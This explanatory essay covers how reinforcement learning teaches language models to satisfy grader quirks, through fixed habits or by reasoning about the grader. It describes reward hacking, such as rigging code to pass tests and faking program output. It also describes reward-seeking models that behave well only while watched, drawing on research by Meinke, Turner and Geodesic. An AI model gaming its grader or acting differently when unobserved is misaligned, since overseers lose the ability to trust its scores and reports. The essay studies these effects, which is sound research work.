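# Fixed habits or reading the grader: how models trained by reinforcement learning respond to grader quirks

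## What is a grader quirk, and in what ways can a model learn to satisfy it?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, after a first stage called pretraining. In pretraining, the model acquires its language and most of its knowledge by learning to predict text from a very large body of writing. Reinforcement learning then shapes how the model answers, including whether it solves the problem, how long its answers are, and what tone it takes.

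The scores come from a grader. This may be a person, a reward model (a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would choose), a language model acting as judge, or a program that compares a final answer with a key or runs code against tests. Every grader rewards or penalises some features that the developers didn't mean to count, such as the length of an answer. These are the grader's quirks. A model in training tends to learn them along with the intended standard. It can do so out of habit, or by working out what the current grader rewards and supplying it. The two can look identical as long as the grader stays the same.

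### How scores change a model

Training runs in a loop. The model receives a prompt and writes an attempt at it, usually with some reasoning before the answer; one such attempt is a rollout. The grader turns the rollout into a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the many numerical settings that determine its behaviour. At any moment the model amounts to a policy, a rule that gives each possible output y a probability π(y | x) given the prompt x. Policy-gradient methods, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out in compact form, move the weights in the direction

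E[(R(x, y) − b(x)) ∇ log π(y | x)]

Here R is the score, b(x) is a baseline for that prompt, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make output y more likely. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Without a baseline, scores of 6, 7 and 8 would all make their rollouts more likely, and only the slight differences between those increases would distinguish better rollouts from worse ones. Subtracting the same number from every score for a prompt leaves the average update unchanged and removes much of the random variation in the updates.

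A sensible baseline is the score the model can expect on that prompt. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a separate network to estimate it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network: the model attempts the same prompt several times and the group's own average serves as the baseline. Rollout i in the group then has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

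*DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported a much larger run, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps. Both limited the size of each update and penalised the policy for drifting too far from a reference copy.

In an invented example, a grader marks answers to "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" out of ten for content, then adds two points if the answer is a numbered list. Of four rollouts, two are prose answers with a content mark of 7, one is a prose answer with a 6, and one is a list with a 6. The final scores are 7, 7, 6 and 8, with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. The two better prose answers get an advantage of 0, the weaker one gets −1.41, and the list gets +1.41. Training therefore makes the list more likely, although two of the prose answers had better content.

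Suppose that some weeks later all four rollouts are lists with content worth 7. Every score is 9, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Such groups are common even when the grader is correct, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders.

In the basic form of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, including the tokens of the written reasoning. The advantage therefore doesn't identify which part of the rollout earned the points.

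### Quirks and noise

The exercise question comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which rewrote answers to increase one feature while keeping the rest roughly the same, and checked which version reward models and language-model judges favoured. They chose the more structured version, typically a list, 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Part of the preference for structure comes from people. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. So whether favouring a feature counts as a quirk depends on what the developers intended, and human raters can have quirks too.

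A preference for a confident tone is another example. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models and found that all of them scored a wrong answer higher when it came without hedging. When a correct answer opened with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy in identifying it fell by 22.6% on average. The effect of length varied between models. An older reward model favoured long answers to school mathematics problems, while several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised them.

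Even a simple program has quirks. An answer checker that compares strings may accept "1/2" and reject "0.5". Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model judge that approved a response that contained only a colon.

A quirk differs from random noise in the scores. An error is random if, once one knows whether the answer was truly right or wrong, nothing else about the prompt or the answer affects the chance of a mistake. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, which slows learning, but no way of writing earns anything extra. Models can tolerate a good deal of this. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark although the rewards for 40% of the questions were the wrong way round, against 75.85% with clean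 rewards. (Another model collapsed at 30%, so the tolerance is not universal.)

A model can learn to satisfy a quirk because the quirk depends on something the model can produce or avoid. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using long sums of decimal numbers and a grader that accepted any output containing a chosen word, whatever the answer. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and mostly still did the sum properly. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code and invented the program's output, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero. The model could learn only triggers that already appeared at least occasionally in its own rollouts. Triggers that were rare at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers disappeared before they could do harm.

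### Three ways to satisfy one quirk

After some training with the invented grader, which gives two points for lists, the model answers the exercise question with a numbered list: better heart health, stronger bones, improved mood. At least three different processes could have produced this answer.

The model may have a fixed habit. In that case, lists have become more likely everywhere, the model would write one with any grader or none, and its computation does not represent a grader. A fixed habit is enough to explain the "Certainly" openings, since a single rule applied throughout the run.

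The model may instead have learned a cue-triggered habit. For example, lists may have earned more reward only on prompts from one dataset, whose questions tend to begin "What are the", so the model learned to answer that opening with a list. The opening may reveal which grader is in use, but the model doesn't use it to infer what the grader rewards.

The model may instead be reading the grader, which can also be called evaluator-conditional reasoning. It infers from the prompt how its answer will be scored, then chooses an answer to suit. For example, given a short factual question, it may infer that the grader is probably a reward model and, because reward models tend to favour lists, answer with a list. The inference may appear in the written reasoning or happen entirely inside the network.

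All three dispositions can produce the same list, word for word, and earn the same score. Telling them apart requires changing the prompt. If the question is reworded as "How does regular exercise benefit health?", a model with the cue-triggered habit stops writing a list, while a model with either of the other dispositions still writes one. If the original wording is kept but the prompt adds that the answer will go to an examiner who marks down numbered lists, only the model that reads its grader should switch to prose. This second test is imperfect because a model that merely tries to please the user might take the added line as a request. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training a model to believe that the grader rewards one thing and that the user or developer prefers the opposite, then observing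 which it follows.

The same model may rely on habit in ordinary chat and reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat the distinction as a matter of degree that depends on the kind of input.

### What reward does to the model

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a model trained on reward need not pursue reward, and so need not be reading its grader. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. In the basic form of these methods, the model does not receive its score while it is answering. The score is used afterwards, as a multiplier in the update. Turner suggested replacing the word "reward", which has overtones of pleasure, with "cognition-updater".

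Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before the press, the network has been recognising rubbish and steering an arm, so the press strengthens those tendencies. The robot can do this without thinking "if I put this away, I will get reward", just as it can do it in a blue room without thinking "if I put this away, the wall will be blue". Turner therefore sees no more reason to expect training to strengthen the first thought than the second.

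Turner argues that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. This is a reply to the argument that training should produce reward-pursuers because it selects for whatever gets the most reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as it favours reaching reward. Similarly, as long as lists always earn the two points from the list-favouring grader, "write a list" and "write what the grader rewards" lead to the same answer and the same score, so the scores can't be used to tell which rule a model has learned.

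Suppose two rollouts in a GRPO group give the same list. In one, the model reasons that a list is easier to skim, and in the other, that the grader probably likes lists. Both rollouts have the same advantage, which GRPO applies to every token of the reasoning as well as to the list. The scores therefore don't favour either line of thought, and whichever was more common among the list-writing rollouts gets strengthened more often.

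Turner originally wrote in the essay that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, but withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradients in a November 2022 edit. A policy gradient update changes the weights to make the rewarded output more likely in that situation, and this may strengthen different computations from the ones that produced the output. It is enough here that reward strengthens tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations, and that a model can have such tendencies without representing reward at all.

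The essay also doesn't rule out thinking about reward. Turner remarks that with a broad range of tasks, say mazes and sonnets, such thinking might be reinforced on all of them, while each task-specific skill is reinforced only on its own task. Turner also admits to not having worked out what changes when the learner is a pretrained language model. I expect a large change, since a language model has read about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Its early rollouts can therefore include thoughts about the grader, which the updates can strengthen or weaken.

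### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Many people use "reward hacking" for any case in which a model scores well by the wrong means, which causes much confusion. Meinke (2026) distinguishes it from reward-seeking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, a page of brief notes on the forum LessWrong. A model hacks its reward when it takes high-scoring actions that its designers did not intend. It seeks reward when it reasons about what would score highly and acts on the conclusion. Reward hacking describes the behaviour and reward-seeking describes how the behaviour came about, so a model can do either, both or neither.

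Meinke's example of hacking without seeking is an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. It had no concept of a reward. His example of seeking without hacking is a coding model that sees how to rig its program to pass the tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and writes honest code. If the same model concludes that the rigged program would score higher and submits it, it is both hacking and seeking. A model that solves the problem without thinking about scores is doing neither.

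A model that satisfies a quirk through a fixed habit is reward hacking without seeking reward, at least if the habit is one its developers would not want. A model that reads the grader is seeking reward, and whether it is also reward hacking depends on what the grader rewards. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* also distinguishes undesired behaviour that training reinforces because the reward was badly specified from cheating on a task as the prompt sets it out. Learned quirks are the first kind, even when no one would say the model cheated.

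Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whenever its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior, even if it seeks approval only as a means to something else. Turner's essay is mostly about agents that value reward for its own sake, and would rather get reward without accomplishing the task than accomplish it without reward. Højmark and colleagues also separate reward-seeking from metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. A model can metagame without seeking reward, for example by noticing that it is probably being graded and then disregarding this.

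The difference between habit and reward-seeking matters most when the grader changes. A habit of writing long answers persists under a new grader until further training weakens it, and developers can see it in the meantime. A model that reads its grader behaves differently as its beliefs change, possibly without further training. As Meinke points out, a competent reward-seeker behaves well under oversight and may behave badly once it expects the grader to be absent or easy to fool, so its good scores are weak evidence of how it will behave then.

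One argument is that whether training produces a fixed habit or a model that reads the grader depends on how much the graders differ. If every grader has the same quirk, a fixed habit already collects all the reward the quirk offers, so working out what the grader rewards earns nothing more, and training teaches only the habit. If quirks vary, and the model can detect before answering which kind of grader it faces, no single habit does best with all of them, and reading the grader earns extra reward.

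## If the quirk never changes, does thinking about the grader earn anything?

Reasoning about an unchanging grader earns extra reward only until the model does what the grader rewards by habit. Suppose that throughout training, a grader adds 0.2 to the score of every answer that ends with a summary. In some rollouts, the model reasons about the grader ("whoever marks this will probably like a summary") and always adds one. In the others, it doesn't reason about the grader, and it adds a summary with probability h, the strength of the habit. The answers are otherwise equally good.

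Reasoning about the grader also has a price, here 0.03 per rollout on average. Developers may penalise long outputs, for instance, or cap their length, so that a model that spends words on the grader sometimes runs out of room for the answer. A rollout with such reasoning therefore collects 0.2 − 0.03 = 0.17, and a rollout without it collects 0.2h on average. The gap between them is

0.2(1 − h) − 0.03

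| Habit strength h | Average bonus without reasoning | Bonus minus cost with reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 | +0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | +0.07 |
| 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.03 |

When the habit is weak (low h), reasoning adds a net gain of most of the bonus. This gain falls to zero at h = 0.85 and is negative above that. For any bonus b and cost c, the break-even point is h = 1 − c/b, so raising the bonus to 1 at the same cost would move it to h = 0.97.

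The habit grows in the meantime, because at any value of h an answer with a summary scores 0.2 more than an equally good answer without one. This bonus makes reasoning about the grader worthwhile at first, but it also strengthens the habit until the reasoning is no longer worthwhile.

Training responds to advantages, which shrink as the reward gap shrinks. If a share q of the rollouts contain reasoning about the grader, their average advantage is (1 − q) times the gap, and the average for the rest is −q times the gap. This is a case of a general rule that *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) borrows from evolutionary biology: a trait of a model's outputs becomes more common only to the extent that it correlates with whatever training is making more likely.

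### A bonus that every attempt collects

Once every answer in a GRPO group ends with a summary, the bonus raises each score and the group's mean by the same 0.2. It then gives no answer an advantage, however the model came to write the summaries.

The points lost to reasoning can still affect training, sometimes by a surprising amount. For example, suppose four answers early in training each have content worth 0.7. One also contains reasoning about the grader and a summary, and scores 0.87, while the other three have neither and score 0.7. The reasoned answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and the others −0.58. Late in training, all four have summaries. Three include them out of habit and score 0.9, while the reasoned one scores 0.87, so its advantage is now −1.73 and theirs is +0.58. The 0.17 gain and the 0.03 loss produce updates of the same size because GRPO divides by the standard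 deviation, which removes the scale.

This happens only when the answers' rewards are otherwise equal. Suppose two of the four answers are right, worth 1, and two are wrong, worth 0. The standard deviation is then about 0.5, and a penalty of 0.03 lowers a rollout's advantage by only about 0.03, for example from 1 to 0.97 for a right answer. A small penalty may therefore remove reasoning about the grader quickly on easy prompts but slowly on hard ones, where differences in correctness affect the advantage much more.

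A length penalty also mainly discourages written reasoning about the grader. A model that infers internally what the grader rewards, without writing about it, uses no extra words, so the penalty doesn't affect that inference.

### When the reasoning is free

If thinking about the grader carries no penalty, the gap is 0.2(1 − h). The gap is positive while the habit is forming and zero once it is complete, so training first makes this thinking more common and then, on average, stops affecting it.

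How much reasoning about the grader remains after training depends on the initial policy. Suppose that 1% of rollouts contain such reasoning, and that h is 0.1 among the rest. Out of 1,000 answers, 10 have a summary because the model thought about the grader, 99 have one out of habit, and 891 have none. Training eliminates the 891. The other two groups earn the same score, so if both grow by the same factor, the reasoned answers end up as 10 out of every 109, or about 9%. Reasoning about the grader is then about nine times as common as it was at the start, but it no longer improves the score because all the remaining answers have a summary.

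Theoretical work disagrees on whether equally rewarded answers grow by the same factor. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, modelled training by having each output's probability grow in proportion to its advantage. They concluded that GRPO leaves the ratio between two correct solutions unchanged, apart from random drift due to sampling. (Under STaR, an older method that retrains a model on its own successful attempts, whichever solution starts out more probable takes over.) Drift alone can still eliminate one of two equally good solutions. If that happens in the summary example, the chance that only the reasoned kind survives equals its share when the drift began, about 9%.

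Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They considered a mixture of fixed policies and let ordinary gradient ascent adjust the weight of each. Policies that earn less than the best fade away. Among those that earn the most, a policy that starts out more common extends its lead. This happens because the update to each policy's parameter is its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so when advantages are equal, the more common policy gets the larger update.

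In the example, if reasoned summaries, habitual summaries and answers without a summary are treated as three options, Barzdukas and colleagues' rule makes the reasoned kind rise from 1% to a peak of about 1.8%, then fall. By the time only 1% of answers lack a summary, the reasoned kind is down to about 0.4%, compared with 9% under proportional growth. Under both rules, some reasoning continues after it has stopped being useful. Neither rule describes a real language model exactly, because all of the model's outputs depend on the same weights and an update to one changes others.

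Barzdukas and colleagues also tested their idea on a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They first trained it to answer multiple-choice questions either as "Alice", who gives correct answers to questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, or as "Bob", who does the reverse. After reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were the same apart from the label. The same pattern appeared when the two policies were distinguished by reasoning in English or Chinese instead of by name. So outcome rewards can select a way of reasoning that they don't directly reward, because of the answers it comes with. Because Alice and Bob scored differently on the A questions, the experiment supports the claim that policies with lower rewards become less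 common, but leaves open what happens when policies are rewarded equally.

A penalty for reasoning changes the outcome only gradually. Under proportional growth, with raw scores and a penalty of 0.03, the reasoned share rises from 1% to a peak of about 4.5% when h is 0.85. It then takes about four times as many steps to fall back to 1% as it took to rise. A training run may well stop before then.

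Leftover reasoning may also have no effect on the answer. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an essay on LessWrong, describes explicit and implicit reasoning as competing during training. A model may first work out the answer in writing and later learn to find it in a single pass through the network. Written reasoning then no longer correlates with higher reward, and whatever mix of the two exists when training converges remains. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) gives some evidence that written reasoning can stop affecting the answer. On some reasoning tasks, cutting the reasoning short left the distribution of a trained model's answers essentially unchanged, which suggests that the model had settled on an answer before it began to write.

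Late in a long training run with a constant quirk, a model's remark about what graders like is weak evidence that the model is reading its grader, because it might add the summary even without the remark. To find out, one would have to remove or alter the remark and see whether the summary disappears.

### Where the policy starts

Geodesic, a research group, studies how a model's properties before reinforcement learning affect the result. In a set of toy models, Geodesic gave a policy three actions, two with the same high reward and one with a lower reward. When training followed the exact gradient, whichever high-reward action was more likely at the start came to dominate.

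Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts, so Geodesic also simulated that. Even a policy that began with the two good actions equally likely could end up strongly favouring one of them, depending on which it happened to sample in the first few steps. Small batches and a high learning rate made the final policies vary more. The simulated algorithm matches GRPO with one update per batch and no division by the standard deviation, and Geodesic expects GRPO itself to behave similarly. An early lead tends to grow, as in the analysis by Barzdukas and colleagues. In that analysis, which of the equally good options ends up favoured depends only on the starting weights, but in Geodesic's sampled runs it can also depend on chance, as in the account by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar.

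In another model, the options are patterns of thought instead of actions. One pattern usually fails the task, while the other two, "aligned" and "misaligned", succeed equally often in training but behave differently elsewhere. Geodesic ran training from several starting mixtures of these two and found identical learning curves on the training task. Only the run that started with more aligned than misaligned thinking behaved well outside training. Similarly, a model that writes summaries out of habit and one that writes them to please its grader would succeed equally often in training but behave differently elsewhere.

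A policy's starting probabilities affect its behavior for a while even when the rewards differ. Geodesic imagined a model that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks and can also cheat in a way that always scores. If cheating was rare enough at the start, the policy first learned to solve tasks honestly and switched to cheating only with more training. With sampling, some starting points that had looked safe still led to cheating. In the summary example, the habit gets 0.03 more reward than reasoning about the grader. A policy that often reasons about its grader at the start may therefore keep doing so for a long time before the habit takes over.

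Geodesic doesn't present any of this as evidence about large models. The simulations have one task and three options, and their results depend on a particular way of turning parameters into probabilities.

### Finding the quirk before the habit exists

So far, 10% of answers written without reasoning have already contained a summary, so training could strengthen the habit from the start. The most serious objection to the claim that a constant quirk teaches only the habit comes from quirks that the model rarely satisfies by accident. Training can't strengthen summaries if no rollout contains one. But a pretrained model may have learned from its training text that graders tend to like summaries before it has any tendency to write them, and reasoning can then lead it to satisfy the quirk sooner than it would by chance.

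Let h start at 0.001 instead of 0.1, with 1% of rollouts reasoning about the grader as before. In a batch of 512 rollouts, the size that *DeepSeek-R1* used, about five would contain a summary because the model thought about the grader, and only one batch in two would contain a summary written by chance. If both kinds grow by the same factor and reasoning is free, the reasoned kind ends up at about 91% of all answers. This follows from a simple formula. With a starting share q of reasoned rollouts, the final share is

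q / (q + (1 − q)h)

where h is the habit's strength at the start. Reasoning ends up as the main source of summaries if it was the main source at the beginning. The grader is just as constant as before and rewards the same thing. A cost of 0.03 doesn't prevent the rise either. The reasoned share still climbs to about 70% before it starts to fall, and needs more than five times as many steps as the climb took to get back to 1%.

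The objection has limits, because it assumes the model guesses the quirk correctly. If reasoning about the grader leads to a summary only with probability g, the gap becomes 0.2(g − h) − 0.03. With g = 0.6, the break-even point drops from h = 0.85 to 0.45. If g is no higher than h, the reasoning gives no net benefit.

A model can plausibly guess that a grader likes summaries, lists or a confident tone. It has no reason to guess that a grader accepts any output containing the word "python", as in one experiment by Egashira and colleagues. Prior knowledge of graders doesn't help with such arbitrary quirks, so the model has to come across the trigger by accident. Reasoning has the largest early advantage when a quirk is typical of graders but unusual in the model's own writing. Some quirks do fit this description, but I suspect they are fairly few, since much of what graders are known to like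 also appears often in the text that models learn from.

### Meinke's model with a single environment

Alex Meinke has worked out this competition mathematically in *Physics of RL*, an essay on when training produces a model that habitually reasons about reward and acts on it. An environment here is a kind of task together with its grader. The model sorts every rollout into one of two branches, reward-seeking or not, and writes the expected reward as

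R = p·s + (1 − p)·l

Here p is the probability of a reward-seeking rollout, s is the average reward of such rollouts (the reward-seeking skill), and l is the average reward of the rest (the local skill, so called because its rules of thumb may work only in that environment). During training, p rises while s is greater than l and falls while s is less than l. Each skill improves at a rate that depends on its own "learnability" and on how many rollouts use it. Both skills have the same maximum, so a model can in principle get a perfect score whether or not it thinks about reward.

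In the summary example, s corresponds to the 0.2 that the reasoned rollouts always receive and l to the 0.2h from habit. When the quirk is constant, the outcome therefore depends on timing. The local skill will reach the ceiling with enough practice, but p may have risen a long way by then.

Meinke starts from a very low p, trains until nothing changes, and finds two ways for reward-seeking to win in a single environment, neither of which requires the grader to vary. In the first, a skill gap, reward-seeking rollouts score higher from the outset, and the local skill doesn't improve fast enough to catch up in time. In the second, a learnability gap, reward-seeking rollouts are no better at first but improve fast enough to overtake the rest. Meinke's wider hypothesis, that a greater variety of environments makes reward-seeking more likely, builds on the single-environment case.

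The skill gap is the early advantage from the summary example, and the effect of learnability is easy to calculate there. Suppose reasoning is free and always finds the quirk. Let the log-odds of reasoning rise at a rate equal to the gap, 0.2(1 − h), and let the log-odds of the habit rise at a rate of 0.2a, where a measures how readily the habit learns. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.) By the time the habit is complete, the odds of reasoning have grown by a factor of

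(1/h)^(1/a)

with h again the strength of the habit at the start. When a = 1 this agrees with the earlier formula. The table gives the final share of rollouts that reason about the grader if the share at the start was 1%.

| Habit strength at the start | Habit learns fast (a = 2) | a = 1 | Habit learns slowly (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 24% | 91% | over 99.9% |

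So training with the same constant quirk can produce a model that hardly ever thinks about its grader or one that nearly always does. Closing summaries are presumably easy to learn as a habit, because one rule covers every prompt. A feature that the model must work out anew for each answer, such as how much technical detail the grader rewards, might take much longer to become a habit.

The learnability gap is harder to judge. A commenter on Meinke's essay suggested that explicit reasoning about reward might lead a model to try effective strategies, even if it was bad at this initially. The commenter also thought it quite plausible that motives closer to the task would bring the best strategies to mind more readily. There isn't a general answer, and it probably differs between tasks.

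In Meinke's model, unlike in the summary example, training can also get stuck. Each branch learns only from its own rollouts, so a habit stops developing once nearly all rollouts are reward-seeking. Suppose that 99% of rollouts reason about the grader, leaving only 1% to practise a habit stuck at h = 0.3. Reasoning then scores 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.03 = 0.11 higher than the habit, so the 0.03 deduction for reasoning doesn't eliminate it. The complete habit would score higher than reasoning, but the model being trained may never acquire it.

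Meinke's version leaves out the effort that reward-seeking takes. Meinke assumes that reward-seeking always does well in training if the model is intelligent enough and the reward can be inferred, and sets aside penalties on the length of reasoning. Another commenter wanted that effort counted, arguing that a model shouldn't learn reward-seeking if it is merely added on top of a local skill, because the effort would be better spent on the skill itself. This seems right to me for a single unchanging grader, as long as the local skill keeps improving.

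### If thinking about the grader trains the habit

Meinke assumes that skill doesn't transfer between the two branches, but calls this assumption probably quite unrealistic. If skill does transfer, the effect depends on the direction.

Meinke sketches a version in which reward-seeking rollouts benefit from the local skill but don't improve it. A model that thinks about its grader can still use everything it has learned about writing good answers, so reward-seeking never has to catch up with the habit and is more likely to win. Meinke left this version out to study the harder case.

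Transfer in the opposite direction strengthens the habit. When a reasoned rollout earns the bonus, GRPO makes every part of it more likely, including the summary. The same weights produce the endings of answers in which the model never thought about the grader. If transfer is complete, each summary the model writes to please the grader also trains it to write summaries without thinking about the grader. In the batch of 512 with h = 0.001, between five and six summaries per batch would then reinforce the habit instead of about half of one, roughly eleven times as many. The trap in Meinke's model also disappears, because unreasoned rollouts are no longer the only ones that reinforce the habit. The model finds the quirk by reasoning and then exploits it by habit, after which any penalty on reasoning pushes the model to reason less.

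It is uncertain how far this happens in large language models, but *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) shows at least that training one such branch can affect another. It concerns hybrid models, which either write out a long chain of reasoning before answering or answer directly, depending on a few markers in the prompt. Reinforcement learning in the direct mode made their answers longer, with more words such as "wait", and moved their internal activity towards that of the reasoning mode. The two modes share the same weights, so this training may have led the models to draw more on reasoning behaviour they already had in the other mode.

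The result shows a tendency to reason spreading into the direct mode, but a fixed habit needs something learned through reasoning to keep working without it. The result could even count against a habit forming, because if training on direct answers can bring out more reasoning, some of that reasoning might concern the grader. I still expect simple features of style to carry over easily, since a summary looks much the same whether or not the model thought about the grader before writing it. A choice that depends on a long chain of inference should carry over less well.

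Meinke doubts that existing training runs could settle such questions, because too many things change at once, and proposes small experiments instead. Researchers would fine-tune a language model to reason about reward fairly often, choose tasks where this helps by a known amount, and then train on one task at a time. They could check whether a larger skill gap makes reward-seeking spread faster and measure how much of each skill transfers to other tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Meinke and others, presents a later framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and checks it on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

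If the quirk never changes, the best policy at the end of training doesn't need a model of the grader, because a habit of always satisfying the quirk already collects the whole bonus. This is a much less reliable guide to what a particular run will produce, since a model may find the quirk by thinking about the grader and then keep doing so. Developers could get some idea of the risk before training by sampling answers from the starting model and counting how often it satisfies the quirk when it thinks about the grader and when it doesn't.

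## What have constant quirks taught real models?

### Goblins

In 2025 and 2026, several ChatGPT models learned to talk about goblins because of a quirk in one reward. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. A check of the model's verbal tics found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model used these words in metaphors.

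ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model to use language playfully and enjoy the strangeness of the world. In training, OpenAI used a reward to encourage this style and applied it only when the Nerdy prompt was present. After GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise in mentions of goblins, the company compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. Nobody had intended it, but the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

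OpenAI tracked goblin mentions over the course of training, and they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. This doesn't fit well with the model having learned where goblins were rewarded, although the distribution of mentions in ChatGPT seems to suggest that it had. Responses with the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

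These findings are compatible if training made creature words more likely everywhere. Suppose the model starts out mentioning goblins in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of other answers, and training then multiplies the odds of a goblin by four under every prompt. The rates become about 4% and 0.04%. Nerdy answers still contain far more goblins, but only because the request for playfulness already produced more of them before training. If the model had learned a cue-triggered habit, mentions should have risen under the Nerdy prompt and stayed roughly flat without it. The model could have learned this distinction because the prompt was part of its input, but graders that neither reward nor penalize goblins don't train it to do so.

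The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as these examples. Some of the rewarded answers that mentioned goblins became examples, and models trained on them became more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A model can pick up a habit by imitation without a grader rewarding it and without learning what the grader prefers.

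OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added a line to the developer instructions for Codex, its coding agent, telling the model to leave goblins out. The company's published account includes no run with only reinforcement learning or only the reused outputs, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the spread.

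It also doesn't report any test of whether the model reasoned about its grader, such as a search of the model's written reasoning or an experiment that changed what the model believed about its grader. The goblins in coding sessions are some evidence against grader-reading, because a model that worked out what each grader rewarded would have little reason to put them there. But they don't rule it out, because a model that wrongly believed graders in general reward whimsical metaphors would have put goblins in the same places.

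### Longer answers

Length is a more common quirk than goblins, and researchers have studied it for much longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter language models with PPO on three kinds of data, each with its own reward model. Answers became longer on all three. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted answers by length into 20-token bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. They attributed the rest of the gain to the shift towards longer answers.

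They then trained models on a reward that measured only length:

1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for web questions. The win rates below show how often language models simulating human raters preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before reinforcement learning.

| Training data | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
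|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 100 → 230 | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| Chat | 59 → 94 | 73% | 63% | 64% |

Length mattered least for technical questions, probably because those answers were already close to the maximum length. The win rates may overstate the gains from both kinds of training, since the simulated raters may also prefer long answers. But length can't explain all of the gains. On web questions, the model trained only for length wrote 118 tokens on average and beat the original model 56% of the time. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers averaged 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

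A length formula is about as constant as a grader can be. It gives the same reward for the same number of tokens whatever the question, so there is nothing to infer from the prompt, and a habit of writing answers of about the right length is enough to get the full reward. The experiment therefore shows that a habit can produce most of the measured improvement. The models trained on the learned rewards may still have had more than a habit, because a model that predicted its grader would reward long answers would also have written them.

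### Does the preference for length still exist?

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are mixed, partly because different graders now lean in different directions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other. Three judges, one of them a Llama model, preferred the longer version, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter version at −0.12. When the shorter version was missing real content, all of them usually chose the complete one.

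By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on a benchmark of chat questions, with the largest value about 0.01. The paper warns against generalising from this result, because the test used only one set of judging instructions and one measure of length bias.

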